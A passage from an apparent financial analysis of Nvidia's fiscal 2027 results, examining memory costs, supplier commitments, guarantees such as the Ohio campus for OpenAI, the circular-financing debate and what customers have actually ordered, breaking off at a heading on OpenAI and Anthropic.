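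Memory prices have still risen a great deal. HBM is sold under private contracts, so the prices Nvidia pays are not public, but the company described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" on the August call and expected prices to rise further in 2027. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers had been told to expect price increases of more than 15% on some AI servers because of memory costs.

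Nvidia's gross margin forecasts give a rough measure of the effect. In July, the margin was 75.0%.

| Period | Forecast in August | Position in November |
|---|---|---|
| October quarter | 74%, plus or minus half a point | 74.8% (actual) |
| January quarter | 71% to 72% | 71% to 72% |
| Fiscal 2028 | 72% to 73% | 72% to 73% |

Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* also attributes the expected decline to memory prices. The November results did not change the low point or the forecast for the following year, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and partial translation of the November call. It attributes the better October margin to a favorable mix of products, so the improvement does not show that memory was getting cheaper. October's margin beat the forecast and January's forecast stayed the same, so Nvidia now expects a steeper fall of about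 3.3 percentage points in one quarter. On $130 billion of revenue, that is about $4.3 billion in gross profit.

The recovery in fiscal 2028 depends on charging customers more. By August, Nvidia had already arranged price increases, which it expected to take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, beginning in February 2027. Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for that fiscal year. This may refer to the same increases, since the margin forecast didn't change. On the November call, management was confident in its pricing but did not rule out adjusting it in response to competition, according to 东方财富网.

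These figures allow an estimate of how much of the July increase came from higher prices. Suppose a system sold for $100 in July and cost $25 to make, including $10 for memory. If Nvidia raises the selling price by 15% and its margin is 72.5%, the system now costs about $31.60 to make. If memory caused the whole increase, its cost has risen 66%, from $10 to about $16.60. At those prices, $160 billion buys only as much memory as $96 billion did before. About 60% of the July increase would then be for additional memory and 40% for higher prices.

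That split depends heavily on the assumptions. Nvidia does not publish memory's share of its costs, and the 15% figure is for some servers, not an average of Nvidia's own prices. If memory was only $5 of the original $25, its price would need to have risen more than 130%, and well over half of the $160 billion would be due to price. New systems may also contain more memory than the ones they replace, which raises costs without any change in price. The estimate still suggests that higher prices were a large part of the July increase, though they can't explain most of the growth over the year.

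### Does buying ahead help or hurt other buyers?

Nvidia argues that it would have fewer systems to sell if it didn't buy ahead. In August, its customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, but the company forecast growth of only about 70% because it couldn't get enough components. It expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that year. Kress told analysts that the supply commitments were "essential" for Vera Rubin and were one reason for Nvidia's confidence in its growth.

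The November results fit this account. Nvidia raised its growth forecast by five points to about 75%, and 东方财富网 reports that additional supply was one of the reasons. Revenue in fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, so the extra five points add about $21 billion. That is much less than the $111 billion increase in commitments, but many of the new contracts may cover later years or replace supply that Nvidia had already expected to buy.

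Long contracts can also lead suppliers to build capacity they would not otherwise risk. Memory makers lost billions of dollars in 2023, when demand fell after a period of heavy investment, so they have good reason to want a customer's promise before they expand again. Huang gave a similar reason for publishing Nvidia's first year-ahead forecast, saying that suppliers and customers were all investing heavily and needed to work from the same numbers.

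New capacity takes time to build, though, and until it is ready, contracts mostly determine who gets the existing output. In July, Nvidia had $92 billion of supply payments due within about six months. Most of those goods must come from factories that were already running, and if Nvidia takes more of their output, other buyers get less or pay more. The Amkor, SPIL and Kinsus agreements are easier to defend because they pay for or reserve added capacity. It isn't known how much of the supply under the much larger memory contracts will come from new factories.

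Making HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity as making the same amount of standard memory, Micron told investors in 2024. For each extra terabyte of HBM it makes, a factory therefore gives up about three terabytes of memory for computers and phones.

Nvidia accepts much of this. Kress said in August that AI construction was causing memory scarcity "in large part". Nvidia also reported in its July-quarter accounts that high memory and system prices had slowed sales of consumer PCs, which is direct evidence of an effect on other buyers. Scott, writing about the $390 billion, goes further and blames Nvidia's purchases for pressure on Apple's profit margins through 2027. Nvidia is certainly a large part of the demand, but other AI chip designers and cloud companies are buying memory too, and neither the PC figures nor Apple's margins show how much of the effect is Nvidia's.

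High margins make it easier for Nvidia to outbid companies that sell cheaper products. Take a hypothetical laptop that sells for $1,000 and costs $850 to make, including $150 of memory. If the price of memory doubles, the maker loses its entire gross profit unless it raises its prices. For $1,000 of Nvidia systems that cost $250 to make, including $100 of memory, the same doubling reduces gross profit from $750 to $650.

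The case is weaker for rival AI chips. AMD, Google and other designers need HBM and advanced packaging from many of the same suppliers as Nvidia. So do some of Nvidia's customers, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing chips, as an analyst pointed out on the August call. None of these companies can use lines that SPIL or Kinsus has dedicated to Nvidia. But large rivals can also sign long-term contracts, and several can afford high prices. Showing that Nvidia had shut them out would require evidence that a rival was willing to pay a similar price and still could not get the parts, which Nvidia's totals don't provide.

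Nvidia also expects to turn away orders through January 2028 because it is short of parts, which is evidence against it having cornered the market. It could still be leaving its rivals even shorter of parts. How SK hynix, Samsung and Micron divide their output among customers would be better evidence of that than the size of Nvidia's commitments.

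## What Nvidia promises on its customers' behalf

Nvidia's customers need buildings and electricity to use its systems. Nvidia helps some of them get both by promising to rent computing capacity from them, signing leases that it expects to pass on, guaranteeing rent and buying shares. These arrangements are separate from its supply commitments. The largest promise is a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data center campus in Ohio. Nvidia will pay only if the tenant, OpenAI, defaults.

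Critics argue that such support inflates demand for Nvidia's chips. The support has been too small to explain much of the company's revenue in 2026, but it could matter more for the sales Nvidia forecasts for 2027.

### Four kinds of support

| Arrangement | What Nvidia promises | Amount in July, in billions of dollars | When Nvidia would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud agreements | To pay AI clouds for computing capacity | 36 | From fiscal 2028 |
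| Leases for third parties | To pay rent unless another company takes over the lease | 20 | Mostly after fiscal 2031 |
| Guarantees, including Ohio | To pay rent if a tenant defaults | up to 108.5 | Only after a default |
| Equity investments | To buy shares in AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, if conditions are met | 25 | 18 by January 2027 |

By October 25, the guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio guarantee still accounted for up to $105 billion of that, so the others had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet paid anything on them. According to an earlier EconoTimes headline, Nvidia was considering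 billions in credit support for a data center that the AI cloud company Nscale planned for Anthropic, which could be part of the increase.

If the $540 billion total that Shilov reports excludes guarantees, the other three arrangements combined probably changed little between July and October. Individual lines could still have changed more, with increases offsetting decreases.

Nvidia said in its August commentary that many AI clouds and model makers are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". A landlord about to spend billions on a building wants a tenant who will still be paying rent in 15 years. Nvidia has a much longer record of profits than most of these companies, so its commitment can secure a site that they could not secure on their own.

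Nvidia's most direct promises on its customers' behalf are the third-party leases, which begin in fiscal 2028 and 2029 and run for about 15 years. Nvidia owes the rent until it reassigns them. Reassignment may not end the risk, because a landlord can insist that Nvidia stay liable if the new tenant defaults. In that case, Nvidia would no longer disclose the obligation as a lease but could disclose it as a guarantee.

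The equity line covers only shares that Nvidia has promised to buy. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Nvidia* (2026) puts Nvidia's investment in OpenAI alone at $30 billion, more than the whole $25 billion line, so Nvidia has probably paid for at least part of that stake already. In a post on the July results, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) counts $101 billion of equity in AI startups and AI clouds that buy Nvidia's chips. That figure is presumably mostly shares Nvidia already owned, at their current value. If so, part of it is a rise in value, not money the startups received. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on all its shareholdings in the first half of fiscal 2027.

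### An AI cloud agreement, step by step

Suppose an AI cloud wants to buy $5 billion of Nvidia systems, mostly with borrowed money, and its lenders worry that too few customers will rent them. Nvidia sells the systems to the AI cloud and records the $5 billion as revenue up front. The AI cloud owns the systems and rents them to startups, model makers, businesses, research organizations and governments.

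Kress said in August that Nvidia reassures the lenders by guaranteeing that it will pay for a minimum, according to Fortune (2026). If the AI cloud meets certain criteria, Nvidia also receives a share of the cloud's revenue from other customers. Nvidia's commentary gives neither the criteria nor the size of the share.

The table uses invented contract terms and shows amounts in millions of dollars a year. The systems bring in $2 billion of rent a year when fully used. Nvidia makes up any shortfall below $800 million and takes 20% of rent above $1.5 billion.

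| How much other customers rent | Their rent | Nvidia pays | Nvidia receives | AI cloud keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | 1,900 |
| Most of it | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| A quarter | 500 | 300 | 0 | 800 |
| Nothing | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The lenders can now count on $800 million a year even if the AI cloud finds no customers. If the cloud had none for five years, Nvidia would pay $4 billion, slightly more than the $3.75 billion of gross profit it made on the sale at a 75% margin. In return, Nvidia would get computing capacity, which it already rents a good deal of for its own research.

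CoreWeave disclosed a real deal of this sort in September 2025. Nvidia had agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others, through April 2032. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion. Newer agreements may be stricter. Nvidia has described its promises to AI clouds as take-or-pay, which could mean that it pays the minimum whether or not other customers want the capacity. In that case, Nvidia would pay $800 million in every row of the table.

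None of the $36 billion in July was due before fiscal 2028. Between $6 billion and $8 billion was due in each of the four years after that, and $9 billion was due later. If the agreements work like the CoreWeave deal, Nvidia could end up paying much less than $36 billion.

US accounting rules limit how far a company can use such payments to raise its sales figures. A seller that pays its own customer must subtract the payment from revenue, unless it gets a distinct product or service in return. Even then, it must subtract anything it pays above fair value. So if Nvidia paid twice the market price for capacity, it would have to subtract half of the payment from its revenue.

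### The Ohio campus

In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to support the land, power supply and shell (the building without its computing equipment) for data centers at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Piketon, Ohio. SB Energy, an energy and data center developer backed by the Japanese group SoftBank, is building the campus. OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts (GW) of data centers there for 20 years. With limited exceptions, these data centers will hold only Nvidia hardware.

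The guarantee makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow. Lenders to a project like this rely on the rent to be repaid, and OpenAI is a young company that has to keep paying it for two decades. If OpenAI stops paying, the guarantee lets the lenders turn to Nvidia.

Nvidia would owe money only if OpenAI defaulted on its lease while the guarantee was in effect. The guarantee takes effect in phases as conditions are met, one of which is that the data centers are ready for service. Nvidia expects the first phase in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028, so none of the $105 billion was in effect when it reported its October results. A building that SB Energy never finishes would apparently not trigger a payment, because its phase would never begin.

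Nvidia's exposure also falls as OpenAI pays its rent. The table assumes that the campus opens in five equal phases a year apart, that the $105 billion equals 20 years of rent, and that each phase's rent stays the same every year. Each phase adds $21 billion to the guarantee and costs OpenAI $1.05 billion a year. The actual schedule may differ. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Start of year | Phases in effect | Rent OpenAI has paid | Most Nvidia could owe |
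|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | about 3 | about 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.5 | 94.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 31.5 | 73.5 |
| 13 | 5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 17 | 5 | 73.5 | 31.5 |
| 21 | 4 | 94.5 | 10.5 |

On these assumptions, Nvidia's exposure never reaches $105 billion, because OpenAI will have paid some rent on the early phases by the time the last one begins. If OpenAI defaulted at the start of year 13, Nvidia would be liable for up to $52.5 billion. If a new tenant took over at 70% of the old rent and the guarantee covered only the difference, Nvidia would pay about $16 billion over the remaining years. A new tenant would be hardest to find if a collapse in demand for AI computing had caused the default.

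In return, Nvidia gets a very large site that is closed to most rival hardware for 20 years. This restriction has some value to Nvidia because OpenAI is designing its own chips. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems at the campus could generate $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. The guarantee doesn't cover the cost of those systems, so OpenAI or a company that finances it must still pay for them.

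Nvidia also has an option to support about 3.8 GW more. At the same rate per gigawatt, using all of it would add about $94 billion to the guarantees.

### Why the guarantee does not belong in a sum with purchases

Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees and $390 billion of supply commitments total $508 billion, but they are different kinds of obligation. Nvidia will probably never pay the guaranteed money, whereas the supply commitments are for components it can build into systems and sell.

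The payments also fall at different times. Under July's schedule, Nvidia was due to pay $179 billion of its $279 billion in supply commitments before fiscal 2029, the year in which the first Ohio phase will start. By the time all of the phases are in effect, Nvidia should have paid nearly all of the $279 billion. It will keep signing new supply contracts, but it will probably never owe today's purchases and the full Ohio guarantee at the same time.

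An alternative is to weight the guarantee by the chance of default. If that chance were 10% and Nvidia lost 30% of the amount outstanding, the $94.5 billion peak in the table would have an average cost of about $2.8 billion. This is closer to how an insurer would price the guarantee, but it can make the risk look too small. OpenAI is most likely to default in a slump, when Nvidia would also have trouble selling the systems it had bought components for. The guarantee would then cost Nvidia far more than the average.

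### The circular financing dispute

"Circular financing" is the critics' name for a loop in which a supplier's money comes back to it as sales. In Nvidia's case the argument runs like this:

1. Nvidia gives a customer money or credit.
2. The customer uses it to buy Nvidia hardware that it could not otherwise afford.
3. The demand that Nvidia reports is therefore larger than the demand from customers who pay their own way.

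Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent did something similar in the late 1990s. They lent money to young network operators, booked the sales, and took large losses when many of the operators failed.

Tunguz makes a similar argument about Nvidia's July quarter, when sales to hyperscalers grew by 13% from the previous quarter and sales to all other data center customers grew by 25%. Tunguz argues that Nvidia funded those other customers with longer payment terms, equity, leases and guarantees. Colliander (2026), in the Swedish article *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* ("Nvidia's hidden billion-dollar risk"), also writes that Nvidia finances its own customers, and adds that its commitments have grown fortyfold in three years. However, most of those commitments are to suppliers, so their growth is poor evidence of customer financing.

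Nvidia itself lists arrangements that support some of its customers, but the payment terms are a weak example of that support. Customers took an average of 60 days to pay in July, up from 45 in April, which at July's sales amounts to about $16 billion of extra credit. Nvidia attributed the change to large agreements with "certain investment-grade customers", meaning companies with strong credit ratings, which few AI startups have. The growth gap that Tunguz noticed also reversed in the October quarter, when sales to hyperscalers grew by 23% and other data center sales by 18%.

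How much hardware the support pays for depends partly on how much cash leaves Nvidia. The table compares each arrangement with Nvidia's revenue, using about $740 billion for fiscal 2028, the figure implied by Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth. It uses the same figure for payments due after that year.

| Support | Payments | Revenue for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity investments | $18 billion from late July 2026 to January 2027 | $246 billion in the same two quarters | 7% |
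| AI cloud agreements | $6 billion in fiscal 2028 | $740 billion | under 1% |
| Leases for third parties | About $1 billion a year from fiscal 2029 | $740 billion | under 1% |
| Ohio guarantee | About $5 billion a year if OpenAI paid no rent on the full campus | $740 billion | under 1% |

So even if AI companies had spent every dollar of Nvidia's new equity investments on its hardware, those purchases would account for about 7% of its revenue over those two quarters. The real share is probably lower, because the companies also spend on salaries, electricity and other suppliers, and some of the promised investments may not go ahead.

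These percentages leave out borrowing, which is the critics' best point. In the hypothetical AI cloud agreement, a promise to pay at most $4 billion over five years made a $5 billion purchase possible. If every agreement had that ratio, the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements would support about $45 billion of sales, or roughly a tenth of Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2027. Equity investment also helps a company borrow. The Ohio guarantee can hardly have raised revenue so far, because the campus won't be ready for hardware until 2028 at the earliest.

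Sales to all customers who might depend on Nvidia's support give an upper limit on the sales that do. AI clouds and industrial and enterprise customers accounted for $47.5 billion in the October quarter, or 41% of Nvidia's revenue, though many of them get no help from Nvidia. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, treated the July results as the toughest rebuttal yet to people who see a bubble in AI, and stressed how much business came from outside the hyperscalers. That spread of customers reduces Nvidia's dependence on a few giants, but it doesn't answer the charge of circular financing, because the AI clouds that Nvidia supports are in that same group.

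Kress estimates that the major AI labs will contribute about 15% of data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. That is roughly $60 billion, some of it through cloud companies that buy the chips and rent them to the labs. In August, according to Fortune, Kress expected the labs to contribute about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year, which would be around $185 billion at the current forecast. If both estimates are right, the labs account for about two-fifths of the growth Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028. The labs still have to raise much of that money, so the criticism applies more to the forecast than to the sales Nvidia has already made.

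Nvidia's strongest reply is that demand exceeds what it can make, so if a supported customer dropped out, another would take its place and revenue would stay about the same. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, reports that Nvidia could meet only about 70% of demand. The 70% may be a growth rate rather than a share of demand. If supply grew 70% and demand grew 100% from the same level, Nvidia would meet about 85% of demand (170 out of 200).

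A shortage of that size would protect Nvidia from only part of the loss. With fiscal 2027 revenue indexed to 100, customers want 200 the next year and Nvidia can supply 170. If AI labs account for a quarter of the demand and all of them stopped buying, the remaining customers would want 150. Nvidia would sell 12% less than planned, about half the fall it would suffer if no other customers were waiting. This estimate depends on the other customers' forecasts being sound, and some of those forecasts come from AI clouds that expect to rent to the same labs.

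Kress also answers that Nvidia chooses its partners carefully. In August, she told analysts that the investments would earn excellent returns and that "our risk is limited". She described the platform as "fungible and durable", so other customers could use the hardware if one partner changed its plans. This is convincing if a single AI cloud fails while demand is strong, but much less so in a general slump, when many partners would cut back at once. In a short assessment, GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* concludes that the strategy secures customers and power for Nvidia but also exposes it more to those customers' finances. Il Sole 24 Ore warns that trouble at Nvidia could also spread to the companies that rely on its money and guarantees.

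The loop has had a clearer effect on profit than on revenue. When investors value AI companies more highly, Nvidia's stakes in them are worth more, and it reports the gain as income. Gains on shares, including stakes in companies that are not its customers, made up about 17% of its pretax profit in the first half of fiscal 2027. They had almost no effect in the October quarter, when Nvidia earned $2.70 a share under standard accounting rules and $2.68 by its own measure, which excludes such gains.

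## What customers have ordered

Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments is good evidence that the company expects its sales to keep growing, but poor evidence of how much computing capacity customers have committed to buying, because Nvidia has not published a total for binding orders. Customers have announced very large spending plans, but these also cover buildings, electricity and other companies' chips, and the same hardware often appears in several announcements.

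Estimating customers' capacity from Nvidia's purchases requires four assumptions: that Nvidia buys only what it expects to sell, that it bases those expectations on orders, that the orders are binding, and that hyperscalers and AI labs placed them. There is fairly good evidence about what Nvidia expects to sell and who uses its hardware, but little about how far ahead customers have ordered or whether they could still cancel.

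### How closely purchases follow expected sales

Current demand is clearly strong. 东方财富网 reports from the November call that customers renewing multi-year rental contracts for Hopper chips, which are two generations old, were paying up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers got Vera Rubin running in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation, so they don't seem to be storing the hardware unused. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that Kress said on December 1 that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls. It also describes the $390 billion as supply commitments, which supports the narrower reading of that figure.

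Even so, it can make sense for Nvidia to buy more components than it will probably need. Suppose a system sells for $100 and contains $27.50 of components, in line with the 72.5% gross margin Nvidia expects for fiscal 2028. If Nvidia buys the components and sells the system, it makes $72.50. If no customer appears and the components are worthless, it loses $27.50. On average, buying the components pays off as long as the chance of a sale is above 27.5%.

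The real threshold could be higher, because a surplus would push down the price of everything else Nvidia sells, or lower, if the components fit a later product. But with margins this high, a shortage costs Nvidia much more than some leftover components, so part of the $390 billion may be for sales that Nvidia considers possible but unlikely.

The purchases also extend beyond Nvidia's published forecasts, which end in January 2028. As of July, $100 billion of its supply payments were due after that date. At the same margin, that would buy the components for about $360 billion of products. A few customers have announced plans for those later years.

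### Five kinds of evidence about demand

News reports often call any large number from Nvidia "orders". The table ranks the kinds of evidence by how much a customer would normally lose by backing out.

| Evidence | What it means | What backing out costs the customer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding order | A contract for stated products, with a penalty for canceling | The price or a cancellation fee | Nvidia has not published a total |
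| Multi-quarter agreement | A large purchase that Nvidia delivers over several quarters | Depends on the contract | Purchases by "certain investment-grade customers" in the July quarter |
| Announced deployment plan | A public statement of how much hardware a customer intends to install | Perhaps only some embarrassment | Amazon's plan for 2 million more GPUs |
| Visibility | Nvidia's own estimate of future sales it can already foresee | Nothing | $500 billion in November 2025 |
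| Revenue forecast | What Nvidia expects to sell, after allowing for supply | Nothing | Growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028 |

A multi-quarter agreement can be at least as binding as an ordinary order if the customer has paid a deposit. A deployment plan may also rest on a firm contract that neither company has described.

On Nvidia's August call, Kress said the company had received purchase orders for Vera Rubin from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and system maker. This is the call's most direct evidence of orders, but Kress gave no amounts or delivery dates, so the orders could cover the next three months' supply or two years' supply. System makers also resell what they buy, so their orders partly reflect guesses about other companies' demand.

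### How well "visibility" has predicted sales

In November 2025, Nvidia's executives said they had "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips. According to National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*, this was cumulative revenue from the Blackwell and Rubin generations through the end of 2026, and Nvidia had already delivered $150 billion of it. That would have left about $350 billion in sales. Fortune's *nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) describes the full $500 billion as spending over the following 14 months, which appears to overstate what was still to come.

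Actual sales have since passed that figure or are about to. The table uses all data center revenue, which includes some older chips. Hopper, however, brought in only about $2 billion in the October 2025 quarter, according to a summary of that quarter's call by the software company VectorShift. The last row assumes that data centers keep their current share of Nvidia's revenue and that sales are spread evenly across the quarter.

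| Period | Data center revenue, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Quarter to January 2026 | about 62 |
| Quarter to April 2026 | about 75 |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 89 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 108 |
| Late October to the end of December 2026 | about 83 |
| Total | about 417 |

If the January quarter goes as expected, Nvidia will have sold roughly a fifth more than the $350 billion. That would be a good result for a forecast made 14 months ahead, and evidence against the idea that Nvidia's estimates are mostly wishful. It wouldn't show that customers had signed for the full $350 billion in November 2025. "Visibility" has no definition in accounting rules, and Nvidia can include demand it considers likely as well as orders it holds. NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) opened with the usual warning that forward-looking statements rest on current expectations and involve significant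 risks.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with US export limits, but the sizable Chinese orders it expected never came in the October 2025 quarter. Huang had put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia now excludes data center computing sales in China from its forecasts, so another shortfall there would not affect them. Still, the case shows that a government can remove a large group of customers faster than Nvidia can change its supply plans.

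By August 2026, the estimate had grown to $1 trillion over three years, as the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon recalled on that month's call. Nvidia then forecast 70% growth for fiscal 2028. Rasgon calculated that this was worth roughly $200 billion more than the earlier outlook. In November, Nvidia raised the forecast to 75%.

The November increase added about $34 billion to expected fiscal 2028 revenue, consistent with the "tens of billions" that Oreskovic reports. About $21 billion comes from the additional five percentage points of growth on fiscal 2027 revenue. The rest comes from a higher starting point. October-quarter revenue beat the August forecast by nearly $8 billion, which becomes about $13 billion after 70% growth.

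### Why the growth forecast is not a count of orders

If supply limits Nvidia's sales, as it says, the growth forecast mainly reflects how many components the company can get. Nvidia could then have raised the forecast to 75% because suppliers had promised more, even if customers had ordered nothing extra. In November, Nvidia attributed the increase to both additional supply and demand.

Nvidia's confidence in its revenue forecast is based partly on the purchases, so it is risky to use the forecast to confirm that the purchases reflect real demand. Anyone who cites the two as separate evidence of demand is partly counting the same evidence twice.

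Nvidia considers more than orders when making the forecast. Kress said in November that the company also took account of whether data centers would be ready, how strong and lasting final demand was, and whether customers could raise the money. These factors would matter much less if customers had already paid large deposits or signed contracts they could not get out of.

Nvidia has better information about its customers than it used to. Huang said in August that a customer often has to secure land, power and a building two or three years before it can install any hardware. Nvidia now gets involved in that planning, so it can see projects long before it receives an order. A company that has leased a site and arranged its electricity has a strong reason to buy chips. It can still delay, and it can choose a different supplier unless the site is reserved for Nvidia hardware, as the Ohio campus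 is.

### Whether customers can back out

Nvidia has warned in its annual reports for years that it sells mostly through purchase orders, which customers can generally cancel, change or delay with little notice and no penalty. Individual contracts may be stricter, but the warning is a reason not to assume that customers are as firmly bound to Nvidia as Nvidia is to its suppliers.

The July results contain some evidence of longer agreements. Customers were taking longer to pay because Nvidia had given longer payment terms to some that had agreed to large purchases shipping over several quarters. But later payment does not make an agreement harder to leave. A customer that pays 60 or 90 days after delivery, rather than putting down a 20% deposit, loses no money by canceling later shipments unless its contract includes a penalty.

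Firm long-term orders should appear in Nvidia's accounts as contracted sales it has yet to fulfill. Nvidia reported about $1.7 billion of such sales at the end of January 2025. If customers have since signed binding contracts for two or three years of hardware, the figure should now be much larger. A framework agreement under which the customer places separate orders later might not count. The October 2026 figure should be in the delayed quarterly report, which Kress described on December 1 as nearly complete. That figure would be better evidence of what customers have committed to buy than the size of Nvidia's supply commitments.

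Shortages also tend to inflate orders. Suppose an AI lab needs 100 racks and asks three cloud companies for them, planning to accept whichever offer comes first. Each cloud company adds 100 racks to the forecast it sends to Nvidia, which then sees demand for 300. When supply improves, the lab signs one contract and the other 200 racks disappear from the forecasts. The network equipment maker Cisco had a similar problem around 2000, when customers who feared long waits ordered more than they needed. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 after demand collapsed.

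Nvidia has some protection against this. When allocating scarce hardware, it first considers whether a customer's data center is ready and its funding is in place, according to 东方财富网. It also charges everyone the same prices, so customers can't get hardware sooner by paying more. A cloud company with one available building would struggle to get hardware for three. The rule works best for the next few quarters, when Nvidia can check whether a building has power. It is less useful for 2028 because many of those sites don't exist yet.

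Rising hardware rents also suggest that most near-term orders reflect real demand. If customers had ordered much more than they could use, the spare capacity should be pushing rents down. But rents reflect demand only for hardware already running. They could stay high through 2027 and fall in 2028, when more supply arrives.

### Who buys the hardware and who uses it

Hyperscalers have consistently bought a little more than half of Nvidia's data center products this fiscal year. The April figures below come from the growth rates Nvidia gave on its August call. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

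| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | about 43 | about 32 | 58% |
| July 2026 | 49 | 40 | 55% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% |

The second group is varied, but few of its customers seem to be ordinary companies that put large systems in their own buildings. In the 12 months to July, sales of such on-site systems came to $8 billion in the car industry and $7 billion across finance, manufacturing and health care, together about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Governments account for some of the rest of the group, mostly through regional AI clouds.

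AI clouds are harder to classify because they rent out the hardware they buy. Their customers include AI labs, startups, government agencies, and hyperscalers that can't build fast enough. Nvidia records the sale under the buyer, so a rack that CoreWeave buys and Microsoft rents counts as a sale to an AI cloud.

AI labs get most of their computing through cloud companies, but some have started to build their own data centers. Nvidia attributed part of the second group's growth in the October quarter to these labs. Kress said in August that about a quarter of next year's business was expected to come from labs that Nvidia supports financially, and that the rest of its hardware would go to companies with investment-grade credit ratings or to customers backed by such a company.

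Hyperscalers and AI labs use most of the capacity behind Nvidia's demand, but they account for a smaller share of the orders. When an AI cloud buys a rack before finding a tenant, Nvidia has an order, but no lab or hyperscaler has secured that capacity.

### What the largest customers plan to spend

The biggest cloud companies publish their purchase commitments, leases that have not started, and capital spending on servers, buildings and other equipment. They often also give a capital spending plan for the year ahead, which they can change.

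In August, Kress said that the five largest hyperscalers would spend a combined total of nearly $800 billion on capital projects in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Both figures are forecasts, and the 2027 figure is less certain. The companies' own disclosures from around the start of 2026 show that the spending is varied.

| Company | Disclosure | Date | What else the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
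| Amazon | About $200 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 | February 2026 | Its own Trainium chips, data centers, warehouses |
| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion planned for 2026 | February 2026 | Its own TPU chips; about 40% for data centers and networking |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion planned for 2026 | January 2026 | Its own chips, data centers |
| Microsoft | $37.5 billion of capital spending in one quarter | October to December 2025 | About a third for long-lived assets such as buildings |
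| Oracle | $248 billion of leases not yet started, with terms of 15 to 19 years | November 2025 | Almost entirely data centers and cloud capacity |

Oracle's leases are the firmest commitments in the table, but they are the furthest from being orders for chips. A company that has rented a building for 15 years will want to fill it with hardware, but it may not choose the hardware until the building is nearly ready, and it will probably replace the hardware at least twice before the lease ends.

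If hyperscalers account for the same share of Nvidia's revenue in the January quarter as in the October quarter, they will have bought about $220 billion of its hardware in fiscal 2027, a little over a quarter of the five companies' $800 billion in spending. The share could be somewhat higher or lower, because the customers Nvidia counts as hyperscalers may not match the five companies exactly, and some hardware is sold through system makers that add their own margin.

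Nvidia's share is much larger for a data center that holds only its systems. Huang put the cost of such a site, including everything inside it, at about $60 billion per gigawatt, of which Nvidia could earn about $40 billion, or two-thirds. Its share of overall capital spending is one quarter because hyperscalers also spend on their own chips, ordinary servers and buildings they will fill in later years, so capital spending is not a measure of orders for Nvidia.

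Hyperscalers' capital spending should rise about 63% in 2027, while Nvidia expects its revenue to grow 75%. If Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grow as fast as its total revenue, they will reach about $385 billion, or 30% of the hyperscalers' capital spending, up from 27% or 28%. That is possible, particularly since Nvidia is raising prices, but it requires a slightly larger share of budgets that the hyperscalers could still cut. Any growth in sales to AI clouds and labs would have to be funded from outside those budgets.

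### Amazon's plan for 2 million GPUs

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has announced the most specific plan. Nvidia said in August that AWS would deploy 2 million more GPUs from the October 2026 quarter through the July 2028 quarter. Spread evenly over those eight quarters, that is 250,000 a quarter, or about 3,500 racks of 72 GPUs.

Neither company gave a price for the plan in the August announcement, but Nvidia's figures for the Ohio campus allow an estimate. Nvidia expects each generation of systems there to contain about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including networking and other equipment. At that rate, AWS's 2 million GPUs would cost $200 billion to $267 billion. Half of them would arrive in fiscal 2028 and account for 13% to 18% of the revenue Nvidia expects that year.

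The true figure may well be lower, because some of the GPUs could be older, cheaper models and AWS uses much of its own networking equipment. Kress said AWS "is deploying" the GPUs, which suggests more than a vague intention, but it's unclear from this how many AWS must buy. If AWS has committed to buying all 2 million, its orders alone would support a large part of Nvidia's purchases for the next two years, but if it has ordered only the first few quarters' worth, most of the plan is a forecast.

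Meta has also said it plans to install more Vera Rubin hardware, but the November call included no quantity. Such plans help in judging whether Nvidia's forecast is reasonable, but they can't be added up into a total of locked-in capacity because each may mix firm orders and intentions in different proportions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have signed

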